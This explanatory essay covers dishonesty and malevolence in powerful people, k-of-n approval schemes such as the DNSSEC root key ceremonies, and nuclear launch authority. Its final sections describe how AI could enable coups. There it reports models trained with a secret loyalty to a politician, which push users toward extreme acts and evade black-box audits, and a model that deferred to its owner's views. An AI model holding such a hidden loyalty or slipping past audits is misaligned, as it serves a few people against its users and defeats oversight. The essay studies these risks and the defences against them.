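To test whether dishonest people seek power, economists have studied whether students who cheat want to work for the government. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times and report the numbers, and paid them more for higher ones. The researchers couldn't prove that any single report was false, but about 34 per cent of the students reported totals that fewer than 1 honest student in 100 would reach. Students who cheated were 6.3 per cent more likely to want a government job.

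Cheating on the dice task seems to go with misconduct at work. Hanna and Wang also gave the task to 165 government nurses whose attendance another study had checked at random for two years. Nurses who reported above-average totals were 7.1 per cent more likely to be fraudulently absent. Direct questions about bribery and getting ahead at work did not predict absence, perhaps because people can see which answer looks good. India chooses its officials mainly through competitive exams. These would not screen out the cheats, since the link between cheating and wanting a government job was about the same for able and less able students.

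Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite in Denmark, which often ranks as the world's least corrupt country. They tested 862 Copenhagen students of law, economics or political science. In each of 40 rounds, students thought of a number from 1 to 6, watched a die roll on a screen, and then reported the number they had guessed. They earned a small payment if the reported number matched the roll.

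An honest student guesses right one time in six. A student who cheats in a share *c* of the rounds will on average claim a correct guess in 1/6 + 5/6 × *c* of them. If *Y* is the number of correct guesses a student claims, the estimated cheat rate is therefore:

*c* = 6/5 × (*Y*/40 − 1/6)

A student who claims 20 correct guesses, for example, has an estimated cheat rate of 40 per cent. Barfort and colleagues found that students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36 per cent of the time, and the others 46 per cent. The less honest students cared more about pay, and the Danish government pays less than private employers. When the researchers asked students to choose between government and private jobs at various imaginary salaries, higher government pay attracted more of the dishonest ones.

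Dishonest people therefore don't seem to be drawn to public office in general. They may go where they expect to gain most, which could mean a post that attracts bribes in India and a law firm or bank in Denmark. An AI company that offers both high pay and unusual influence has some reason to worry about either result. But both studies asked students which jobs they wanted and did not follow them into those jobs, and students who lie for small sums may not want power over others.

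### Whom do institutions promote?

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), the best summary of the evidence on psychopathic traits in leaders, combined the results of 92 samples. Psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader and a weak negative correlation with being effective as one, which is reassuring about the average manager. Credé told Medical Xpress (2018) that there was no evidence for the popular belief that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

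Psychologists often call a correlation of about 0.1 weak, but one of that size between psychopathic tendencies and career success could double the proportion of people with extreme tendencies in the highest posts. If the true figure were 0.1 and both measures followed a bell curve, about 53 of every 100 people in the upper half for psychopathic tendencies would be in the upper half for career success, compared with 47 of every 100 in the lower half. The effect would be larger at the very top. About 2.3 per cent of the population would have extremely high scores for psychopathic tendencies (at least two standard deviations above average), compared with about 4.7 per cent of people in the top thousandth for career success. Even in that group, about 19 of every 20 people would not score that high.

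Landay and Harms write in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with these tendencies were less likely to be rated effective. They also suggest that moderate boldness may help a leader make hard decisions. The same boldness could lead an AI executive to release a system while others still had doubts about it.

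*Narcissism and Leadership*, a meta-analysis by Grijalva and colleagues, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but that narcissism had no overall relationship with how effective they were. Extraversion could explain why they became leaders more often. A selection panel that mistakes confidence for competence will tend to promote narcissists.

These correlations can't show whether psychopathic managers applied for more posts or impressed more selection panels. Researchers would need records of the rejected applicants to find out. The evidence also comes mostly from ordinary organisations. Althaus and Baumann argue that where the rule of law has broken down, people who are reluctant to betray or murder their rivals are at a considerable disadvantage. Dark traits could therefore be far more common among dictators than among business managers.

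### Does power change people?

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis published a small experiment in which students managed workers in a simulated business. Some managers could raise or cut pay, transfer workers and fire them, while others had only their title and persuasion. The workers were fictitious, and their output was the same for every manager. Managers with the added powers tried more often to influence the workers, thought less of their work and wanted to keep more distance from them. They also tended to attribute the workers' effort to their own control rather than to the workers' motivation. An AI executive who thought this way might stop listening to warnings from engineers.

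Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested corruption more directly in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers, and could choose to take more for themselves in a way that left the group as a whole worse off. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to exploit the group if they had more followers or more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 participants, people who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. Corruption was highest among leaders who had more power and whose testosterone was higher at the start.

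The result for honest leaders suggests that hiring well may not solve the problem. But a leader with more followers may also have more to gain by exploiting them, so the experiment may show that people respond to temptation without showing that power changes their character. Either way, an AI company should keep checking people after it promotes them and limit what they can take.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) found that power can make some people less selfish. They measured moral identity, which is how central being moral is to a person's self-image. In a laboratory experiment, students wrote about either an ordinary day or a time when they had held power. Each then took between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool. Taking more improved a student's chance of winning a prize, but nobody could win if the group emptied the pool. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about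 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. A survey of working adults found a similar pattern.

Several famous findings about power have failed to hold up:

- In 2010 Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that holding an expansive "power pose" raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people take more risks. They had tested 42 people. Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people in 2015, and found that the pose made them feel more powerful but changed neither their hormones nor their willingness to take risks.
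- In 2006 Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who had just recalled having power more often drew it so that it read correctly only from their own side, which suggested that power made them ignore other people's point of view. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, found no such effect in 2016.
- In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. Records later showed that the organisers had coached the guards to be harsh. When psychologists ran a similar study for the BBC in 2001, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

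The laboratory result from DeCelles and colleagues deserves extra caution because it relied on the same kind of writing exercise as the forehead study. Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual control over other people's money, which is much closer to real power. But no experiment can show how a person is affected by ten years in which nobody dares to contradict them.

### Dictators with advanced AI

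Althaus and Baumann worry less about the average manager than about a few extreme cases. In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, they argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were all malevolent, meaning that each had at least some dark traits to a very high degree. Stalin, for example, turned on former friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler reportedly ordered that the executions of men who had plotted to kill him be filmed, and watched the film repeatedly.

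They see character as only part of the explanation. Wars, poverty and extreme ideologies also matter, and they accept that ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than leaders' personalities. But they think an autocrat's character can make a large difference. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and ruled the same state, yet did far less harm. The comparison is suggestive, though both men also inherited a more settled country than Stalin's and had seen the harm his methods did.

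Advanced AI could make a malevolent leader more dangerous. Althaus and Baumann expect such a person in charge of an AI project to ignore warning signs and skip precautions, because dark personality traits are associated with extreme risk-taking. He might also be quicker to make threats, and an AI system could learn to do the same from him. Their worst case is a dictator who has both an obedient AI and a technology that prevents his death. Stalin's successors were able to undo some of his policies after he died, but people living under this dictator could never expect a successor.

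Althaus and Baumann also worry about the less visible people who train AI. Some training methods depend on the judgement of one person or a small group, whose feedback shapes increasingly capable systems, so they think it extremely valuable to ensure that these people are not malevolent. They admit that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers such as war and extremism is "fairly weak".

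### Measures that nobody could fake

Their main proposal is to develop "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence and use them to screen candidates for posts such as chief executive or head of government. They consider several alternatives to questionnaires and interviews, because clever candidates can lie in both.

| Measure | Why it might fail | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires and interviews | Candidates can see which answers look good | In wide use, but easy to fake |
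| Ratings by colleagues and past associates | Candidates can charm, bribe or frighten the raters | In use for other purposes |
| Background investigations | A careful person may leave few traces | In use by intelligence agencies, but not as a measure of dark traits |
| Tasks that hide which trait they measure | The results say little about the trait | Only a few exist, with low apparent validity |
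| Brain recordings and scans | Researchers lack good examples of the most dangerous people | No screening test; needs substantial scientific progress |

A brain test might show candidates pictures of people or animals in pain. Electrodes on the scalp, or a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain, might reveal pleasure or a lack of distress. But a surgeon who has learned to stay calm at the sight of blood might look callous too.

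Researchers would also need brain data from people they already knew to be malevolent, and the easiest to find are in prison. The standard checklist for psychopathy has one part that covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and another that covers impulsiveness, sudden anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that people who score high on the first part but low on the second are probably the most dangerous, because they can plan, control themselves and avoid arrest. A test built from studies of impulsive criminals could miss them.

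Another option is to test people secretly in staged situations. Some police forces do this with their officers, for instance by having a stranger hand in a wallet full of cash. An AI company could test its engineers similarly, but it would struggle to stage a believable opportunity for its chief executive to seize power.

None of this is a working test. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours endorses the idea of better measures in its short profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, but says it knows of very little work on the topic. Companies may have little reason to pay for such work, since a ruthless executive can be good for profits.

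### Fanatics

A person with no dark traits could still do enormous harm for a cause. Althaus later wrote about this danger in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, which names malevolence and ideological fanaticism as the two human failings that worry him most. His later essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes three features of fanaticism: moral and factual certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. It counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800.

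Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China are evidence for both of Althaus's arguments, since they had fanatical ideologies as well as leaders he considers malevolent. These cases alone can't show how much of the harm came from character and how much from belief. The list of atrocities also includes the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, whose leader believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. A test for callousness might have been little help in predicting what he would do.

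Most people with bad values might change their minds after enough thought and argument, but fanatics treat doubt as evil. They may also believe it is right to make their enemies suffer. In a later discussion, Althaus argued that fanatical values could become locked in, potentially leaving no room for change, trade or compromise. A fanatic who controlled a dominant AI would not need to bargain with anyone who disagreed.

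A test for dark traits would catch some fanatics, because people with these traits are more likely to support political violence, but it would miss the sincere ones. An official who lives modestly, treats her staff kindly and would give her life for her movement might pass even a perfect test for all four traits and still order an AI to crush the movement's enemies. A company could ask candidates about their beliefs instead, but careful fanatics would lie, and the company would come close to screening candidates for their politics or religion.

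### Judging people from a distance

The historical argument relies on biographers' accounts of Stalin, because he never took a personality test. Psychiatrists have embarrassed themselves before by diagnosing a politician they hadn't met. In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the job. More than a thousand who had never examined him said he was not. Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won. Since 1973 the American Psychiatric Association has told its members not to give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak.

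Commentators on AI already judge its leaders in this way. In IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023), Michael Watkins, a professor at the business school, questioned whether OpenAI's Sam Altman was fit to make such decisions. He relied partly on a magazine quotation of Altman saying he kept guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster. But a person can store gas masks because he is anxious, cautious or rich, none of which is a dark trait. Watkins also offered an illustrative fitness test, with items such as "I am a risk-taker", and said that trained psychologists assess the people who control weapons of mass destruction. That is true of the Energy Department's nuclear workers, but not of every missile officer or the president.

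Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that judging anyone's personality is uncertain, especially after the person's death. This uncertainty weakens their evidence that malevolence caused past atrocities more than it weakens the case for testing candidates, who would take the tests themselves rather than be diagnosed from a distance.

### Choosing the dictators in hindsight

Biographers of dictators risk the same hindsight bias as the panel that studied Bruce Ivins, and they may also overlook early cruelty in a ruler who went on to govern well. Althaus and Baumann concede this, but reply that psychopathy strongly predicts murder, including planned murder, so it would be surprising if similar traits played no part in larger atrocities. Their argument makes some causal role plausible but is little evidence of how large that role is. A fairer study would have historians rate many rulers using only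 records from before they took office, with the names removed.

Many people misjudged these men, which weakens another possible objection, that a test would have added nothing because everybody could see what they were like. Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements, and many famous writers praised one dictator or another. Althaus and Baumann add that people who did have suspicions could not prove them and risked reprisals if they spoke. A trusted public test could have turned private doubts into common knowledge.

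Lenin gave his party an unusually good warning about Stalin. In a letter dictated in the winter of 1922–23, he called Stalin too rude and suggested removing him as general secretary. Party leaders discussed the letter after Lenin died in 1924 and kept Stalin in the post. The letter was only one sick man's opinion, and the party did not publish it at the time, as defenders of testing could point out. But the leaders who read it also had political reasons to keep Stalin, which a bad test score would not have removed.

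### Who would control the test?

A government could use a test for malevolence to brand its opponents as psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar when they diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them in hospitals. The supposed symptoms included a wish to reform society. An AI company's chief executive could do the same on a smaller scale by having a troublesome safety researcher tested and announcing that she had failed. Even an honest examiner would wrongly flag many harmless people, as happens with the polygraph.

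Althaus and Baumann warn that tests of candidates for powerful posts could be misused, give wrong results, or unfairly judge people by traits they can't change instead of by what they have done. They answer that society already accepts very intrusive checks when the stakes are high. For a top secret clearance, investigators may interview a candidate's former spouses and read her psychiatric records. Candidates for powerful posts also have a reason to offer evidence that they are trustworthy, and the tests could do some good even if only a few companies or government departments adopted them.

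The comparison with security clearances works better for an engineer than for a president or a founder with voting control, because the people testing such a leader may answer to him or to his rivals. An objective measure that outsiders could inspect would leave less room for abuse, but none exists yet. A company that scored its staff for dark traits today would risk misuse of the scores and still let a clever liar pass.

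## When does dividing authority among several people work?

If a company can't tell which of its staff would misuse a powerful AI, it can still make sure that none of them can misuse it alone. Nuclear forces divide authority in this way, and so does the organisation that guards the internet's most important cryptographic key. But division can leave the greatest danger in place if it doesn't extend to the person at the top. In the United States, for example, it takes two officers to launch a nuclear missile, but the president can order the launch alone.

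### The two-person rule and k-of-n approval

Under the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, nobody may be alone with a weapon or carry out a critical act, such as a launch, alone. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The launch normally also needs a matching command from another crew at a different site. Technicians working on a warhead must each know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, because a partner who doesn't understand the work could watch sabotage without recognising it.

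Under a two-person rule, a traitor has to deceive his partner or recruit him, and an honest partner may report the attempt. But work stops whenever either person is ill. A more flexible arrangement is k-of-n approval, in which any k of the n key holders can authorise an act, but fewer than k cannot.

Cryptography can enforce such a rule without relying on anyone to count the approvals. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret number among several people. To require two of them, whoever sets up the scheme draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two people can draw the line through their points and read off the secret. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Requiring three people takes a curve that three points determine, and larger numbers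 work the same way. Once the holders have rebuilt the secret, anyone with a copy can use it without them, so they should rebuild it only inside a device that nobody can copy it from.

### How much protection the numbers give

Suppose that each of *n* holders has a probability *p* of being corrupt, meaning willing to join in misuse, and that one holder's corruption makes another's no more likely. The chance that exactly *i* of them are corrupt is the number of ways to pick *i* people from *n*, written C(*n*, *i*), times the probability of each such combination. Adding up every case from *k* to *n* gives the chance that enough holders are corrupt to misuse the system:

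P(at least *k* corrupt) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *k* to *n*

In a group of seven holders where any action requires three approvals, each holder might have an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that a particular three are corrupt and the other four honest is then 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or about 1 in 9,800. There are 35 ways to pick three people from seven, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 0.36 per cent. Including the cases with four or more corrupt holders, the chance that enough are corrupt to approve an action by themselves is 0.38 per cent.

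A similar sum gives the chance that honest people can't act when they need to. If each holder has a probability *q* of being unavailable, then:

P(too few available) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × (1 − *q*)ⁱ × *q*ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1

The last column of the table assumes that each holder is unavailable 10 per cent of the time.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough holders are corrupt | Chance that too few are available |
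|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 30% | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% (1 in 266) | 0.018% (1 in 5,700) |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% (1 in 166,000) | 2.6% (1 in 39) |

A higher threshold protects against misuse but makes deadlock more likely. It also lets fewer corrupt holders block an act. Under a 5-of-7 rule, any three can do so by refusing. An AI company should therefore set different thresholds for different acts. Copying the model weights might need five approvals, because nobody can undo a theft. Shutting the system down might need only one. There is a 30 per cent chance that at least one of the seven would abuse that power, but the company could usually restart the system.

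These figures hold only if the holders are independent. Suppose that the chief executive appoints all seven, that he also has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, and that if he is, he picks seven accomplices. The chance that at least five holders are corrupt is then just over 5 per cent, or about 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 166,000, which is about the same risk as giving him the only key. Requiring all seven approvals would not help, because all seven holders would be his accomplices.

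Real holders usually fall somewhere between the independent people the formula assumes and these accomplices. They may work for the same employer, who can dismiss them, support the same political cause or fear the same foreign government. Nobody can reliably measure these links, so a figure like 1 in 166,000 is best treated as what a company could achieve if it removed every such link.

### The internet's root key

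The best-documented use of k-of-n approval protects the domain name system, which converts names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. A forged answer could send someone to a fake bank website, so a security system called DNSSEC lets computers check a chain of cryptographic signatures. The chain starts with one key, the root key signing key.

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through an affiliate. Verisign, a company that maintains the top level of the address book, has a separate key for routine signing. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign sends ICANN the next quarter's public keys a month or two in advance. ICANN's staff then sign them with the root key at a ceremony, in front of outside auditors and volunteers called trusted community representatives.

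Fourteen of the volunteers are crypto officers, seven for each of two secure sites in the United States. IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the ceremonies, requires credentials from three of a site's seven officers before staff can activate the device that holds the root key (*Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy*, 2025). The credentials are smart cards kept in safe deposit boxes. Each box has two locks, and a crypto officer has the key to one while the staff member running the ceremony has the key to the other (Stackscale, *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony*). Other staff open the safes. The officers must stay while the device is active. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes, so the protection comes entirely from controlling access to the room, the boxes and the cards.

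According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, ICANN calls more than three officers to each ceremony in case a flight is delayed, and a ceremony usually takes three or four hours. Another seven volunteers keep cards, and any five of them could restore a backup of the key after a disaster. In *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, IANA asks these volunteers to prove every year that they still have their cards and to be ready to travel at short notice.

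Anyone may apply to be a Trusted Community Representative except employees of ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* lists what staff look for when filling a vacancy, including integrity, sound judgement and a spread of countries and cultures. Successful candidates pass a background check, repeat it every five years and serve without pay, though ICANN offers help with travel and a stipend. ICANN publishes their names. The first group, announced in IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010), included Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, and people from Benin, Brazil, Russia and China. A government that wanted to coerce three officers at one site would probably have to reach people outside its borders.

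These volunteers have narrow powers, although newspapers have sometimes described them as the people who hold the keys to the internet. They can refuse to take part, object during a ceremony and tell the public whether the staff followed the procedure. They can't take the root key home or decide which names go in the address book. The operator may use the key only to sign the root's own set of keys or to prove that it has the key. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, which limits how long a bad one could do harm.

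One weakness of the arrangement is that ICANN appoints all seven officers at each site, so it chooses the people who check it. ICANN reduces this risk by publishing the officers' names, barring its own employees and normally retiring at most one long-serving officer per ceremony. A corrupt management would therefore need several ceremonies to fill a site with accomplices, and the outgoing officers could notice.

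The other weakness appears in emergencies. IANA requires a procedure for ceremonies that too few volunteers can reach. In April 2020, when the pandemic stopped most travel, officers sent their box keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video as the staff signed enough material for nine months. The officers could no longer stop that ceremony by withholding their keys. This was a sensible response to a real emergency, but a dishonest operator would have reason to declare a false one to gain the same control.

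### One person can order a nuclear launch

The United States divides authority over nuclear weapons at the bottom of the chain of command, but the president alone may order their use. According to the Congressional Research Service, he can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. He identifies himself with codes on a card he carries, chooses a plan and sends the order through the Pentagon. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reports that missiles can launch about two minutes after the order.

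The US president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began as a restraint on generals. Truman claimed the decision for himself after the Second World War, but Eisenhower later let some commanders use nuclear weapons if a major attack left no time to reach him. Between 1957 and 1968, standing orders provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Johnson narrowed these permissions, and the last known one seems to have ended in 1992. Submarine crews kept some physical ability to launch without an outside code until 1997. The government gradually solved the problem of subordinates starting a war without permission, but it left the president's own judgement almost unchecked.

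In 1973 an Air Force major named Harold Hering asked about that gap. He had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam and was training for a missile crew as the Watergate scandal threatened President Nixon's presidency. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* recounts that Hering approached his instructor after class and asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had assumed there was some check. The Air Force took him off the course, and he had to leave the service after two years of appeals, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011).

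The Air Force's position had some merit, because if every launch officer could demand proof of the president's sanity, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate, and a junior officer could overrule an elected leader. Hering had seen, however, that under the two-person rule a crew can check that an order came through the proper channel with the right codes but has no way to check whether it is lawful or sane. As Knight-Boyle explains, officers in an underground bunker don't know why the president gave the order or whether an attack is under way. A third officer would not help, because all three would lack the same information.

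Senior officers know more, and some officials have tried to use them as an informal check. In 1974 Nixon's defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told military leaders to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from the president. No written instruction has been found, and the story depends heavily on what Schlesinger and other officials said afterwards, though writers often repeat it as settled fact. Press reports from that August described a watch for any irregular military order, which may not have been specifically about nuclear weapons. If Schlesinger did give the instruction, it had no clear legal force, and an officer who obeyed it could have been defying the only person entitled to order a nuclear strike.

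General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did something similar after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, when he asked officers to call him if a launch order came. He later told Congress that he was in the chain of communication but not the chain of command. Both men were trying to prevent abuse by a superior and had to improvise because no rule gave them a veto.

### Should a president need someone's consent?

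The main argument for letting the US president alone order a nuclear launch is speed. A Russian land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. After officials had detected and assessed the attack, the president might have less than 10 minutes to decide. Supporters say that an enemy is less likely to attack if it expects a quick response, and that an elected civilian should make the decision. They also point out that a president can choose to wait, since American submarines would survive a first strike.

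Critics worry about false alarms and erratic presidents. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexplained order would ask questions, bring in advisers and refuse if it was illegal. Their scrutiny would probably be a real obstacle in peacetime, but a weaker one in a war, when an officer would expect such an order and could more easily believe it was lawful. Lawyers also check the prepared plans in advance, so officers have less reason to object when a president picks one. An analysis on Lawfare argues that a president's order would be lawful and raises the question of whether an officer who refused it could face a court-martial. Officers would have only a few minutes to decide, and the risk of prison could deter them from refusing.

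Most reform proposals restrict a first strike but not retaliation. One bill now in Congress would forbid spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The text Sirota quotes in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* would let a president respond alone once the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies. Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, who both worked on national security under President Clinton, prefer a looser rule. In the Los Angeles Times' *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), they call for at least prior consultation with congressional leaders, except in a declared war or an imminent nuclear attack.

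The case for requiring consent is strongest for a first strike that a president has days to consider, because the argument that a president must act quickly hardly applies. Opponents can reply that the line between a first strike and retaliation blurs when a president believes an attack is imminent, and that allies who rely on American protection might trust it less if consent were required. People also dispute whether Congress may limit a commander-in-chief in this way. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, considers the bills unlikely to pass in the current political climate, although 61 per cent of Americans in one poll were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

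The proposals also differ in how much authority they would divide. A president who only has to consult others can go ahead against their advice. In 2017 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested that the defence secretary should certify that an order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal. This would make a hasty launch harder, but the president chooses both officials and can dismiss them. He can't dismiss congressional leaders, who also owe him less.

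### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the air inside was so hot and foul that men were fainting. In the best-known version of events, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo. He needed both the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, to agree. Arkhipov refused, and the submarine surfaced.

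The evidence for this version is weaker than its fame suggests. The main witness, signals intelligence officer Vadim Orlov, said that Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, then controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting the other two men. Orlov did not describe a formal vote. In Arkhipov's later account, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it. Other Soviet submariners doubted Orlov's story, and they disagreed about whether a captain could lawfully use the torpedo without an order from Moscow.

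If three officers did have to agree, that rule may have prevented a nuclear war. If Savitsky merely asked for advice, the incident shows the value of having a calm colleague aboard, which is a less dependable protection than a rule requiring consent. In either case, Arkhipov was well placed to disagree, because he held the same rank as the captain and did not owe him his job. He was also on that submarine by chance. As the brigade's chief of staff, he could travel in only one of the four submarines sent to Cuba, and a captain on another might have had nobody of equal standing to argue with him.

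### What a useful second consent requires

Dividing authority works only if the people who must consent are appointed by someone other than the person they check, and that person cannot quickly replace them. An AI company could let its directors, its safety staff and an outside body each appoint some of these people. But a chief executive who could dismiss the safety staff at will would still control their share of the votes.

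The holders also need separate information, because independent people who all believe the same false report will fail together, as they would if they were colluding. If seven people approve a release after reading the same two-page summary, the person who wrote the summary has largely made the decision. Each may also read it carelessly because six others are reading it too. The company could give one holder the raw test results, let another question the engineers in private, and have each write down a judgement before hearing the others.

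People must also be able to refuse safely. Hering lost his career for asking a question. A crypto officer who walks out of a key ceremony loses only an unpaid position, which makes a refusal much more believable. Refusing is harder for an engineer with a mortgage and a lot of company shares, and a promise not to punish her means little if the person she refused decides her next promotion. Deadlines add pressure too, so the rules should treat silence or doubt as a refusal wherever delay is safe.

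Even a free and well-informed refusal achieves nothing unless it can stop the act. If five of a site's seven crypto officers withhold their keys, the device stays locked unless staff use an emergency procedure or break in. By contrast, the president can order a nuclear launch even if every adviser in the room objects. People further down the chain of command could still refuse to carry out the order, but an AI that could do their work would remove that obstacle.

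An AI company could have the same gap between approval and control. Suppose that copying the model weights requires five signatures on an electronic form, but three infrastructure engineers can each copy the files without it. The real rule is then 1 of 3. If each engineer has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 14 per cent. To enforce the five-signature rule, the company would have to keep the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only inside hardware that checks for five approvals. Somebody also has to maintain that hardware, and an engineer who can change its software alone can bypass all five approvals.

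## What could a small group do with a dominant AI?

A president who orders a nuclear launch needs officers to turn the keys. Rulers have always depended on other people, and some have fallen because those people refused to obey. A dominant AI is a system, or a group of systems under one control, so far ahead of the rest that no rival can restrain its users. If it could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, the few people who controlled it would have much less to fear from people refusing orders.

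### When people refused

In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The elected government fled, and a general strike stopped trains and factories. Many officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on the third day.

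Soldiers can also stop a lawful commander by refusing orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag legislators out. The soldiers did not do so, and within hours the legislators voted to end martial law.

People often do obey coup plotters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely have them, partly because each soldier expects the others to stay loyal. Plotters therefore try to make a coup look finished before anyone has time to refuse.

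### How AI could replace the people who refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their argument starts from AI systems that are well beyond those of 2025 and outperform the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies of such a system. Each copy would work about five times as many hours a year as a person, so the copies together would equal 5 to 50 billion human workers.

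The estimate assumes the AI needs no more computing than a human brain. If the AI needed a thousand times more, the company would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 million workers, which is still more than any army employs.

Forethought then describes three things that would make a coup easier. The first is an AI workforce that obeys one leader. Suppose a company trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some human engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers reject these because they think they would slow the work down. The AI engineers will then carry out an order to build a hidden preference for the chief executive into the next model, unless a law forbids it. An army could make a similar mistake by buying robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict.

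The second is a secret loyalty, an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. The third is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. An executive could demand unrestricted use of a model that is too dangerous for the public. Once AI systems do the research, few employees would need access to that model.

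These three dangers reinforce one another. A chief executive with obedient AI engineers could have them plant a secret loyalty that outsiders lack the skill to find. Each generation of models could then pass the loyalty on to the next, until some of them ran military equipment. The decisive act might therefore happen inside a company, years before soldiers or robots appeared in the streets.

### How serious are secret loyalties?

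No one has publicly documented a deliberate secret loyalty in a widely used AI system. The closest case is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Users could see this behaviour, so it wasn't secret, but it shows that a model can defer to its owner without anyone ordering it to.

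Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of a small, openly available model to secretly favour one politician, to see whether auditors could find the loyalty. The model encouraged users to commit extreme acts that would help that politician in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger the loyalty, and in almost none of the others. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

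The auditors could talk to the models but could not look inside them. They found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about. When they knew, 10 to 17 per cent of their direct questions exposed the loyalty in the three main models, compared with 3 per cent or fewer in three other versions. These rates are low, but an auditor with a list of suspects can ask about each one many times. A separate check worked better, in which another AI model read samples of the training data and picked out many of the planted examples.

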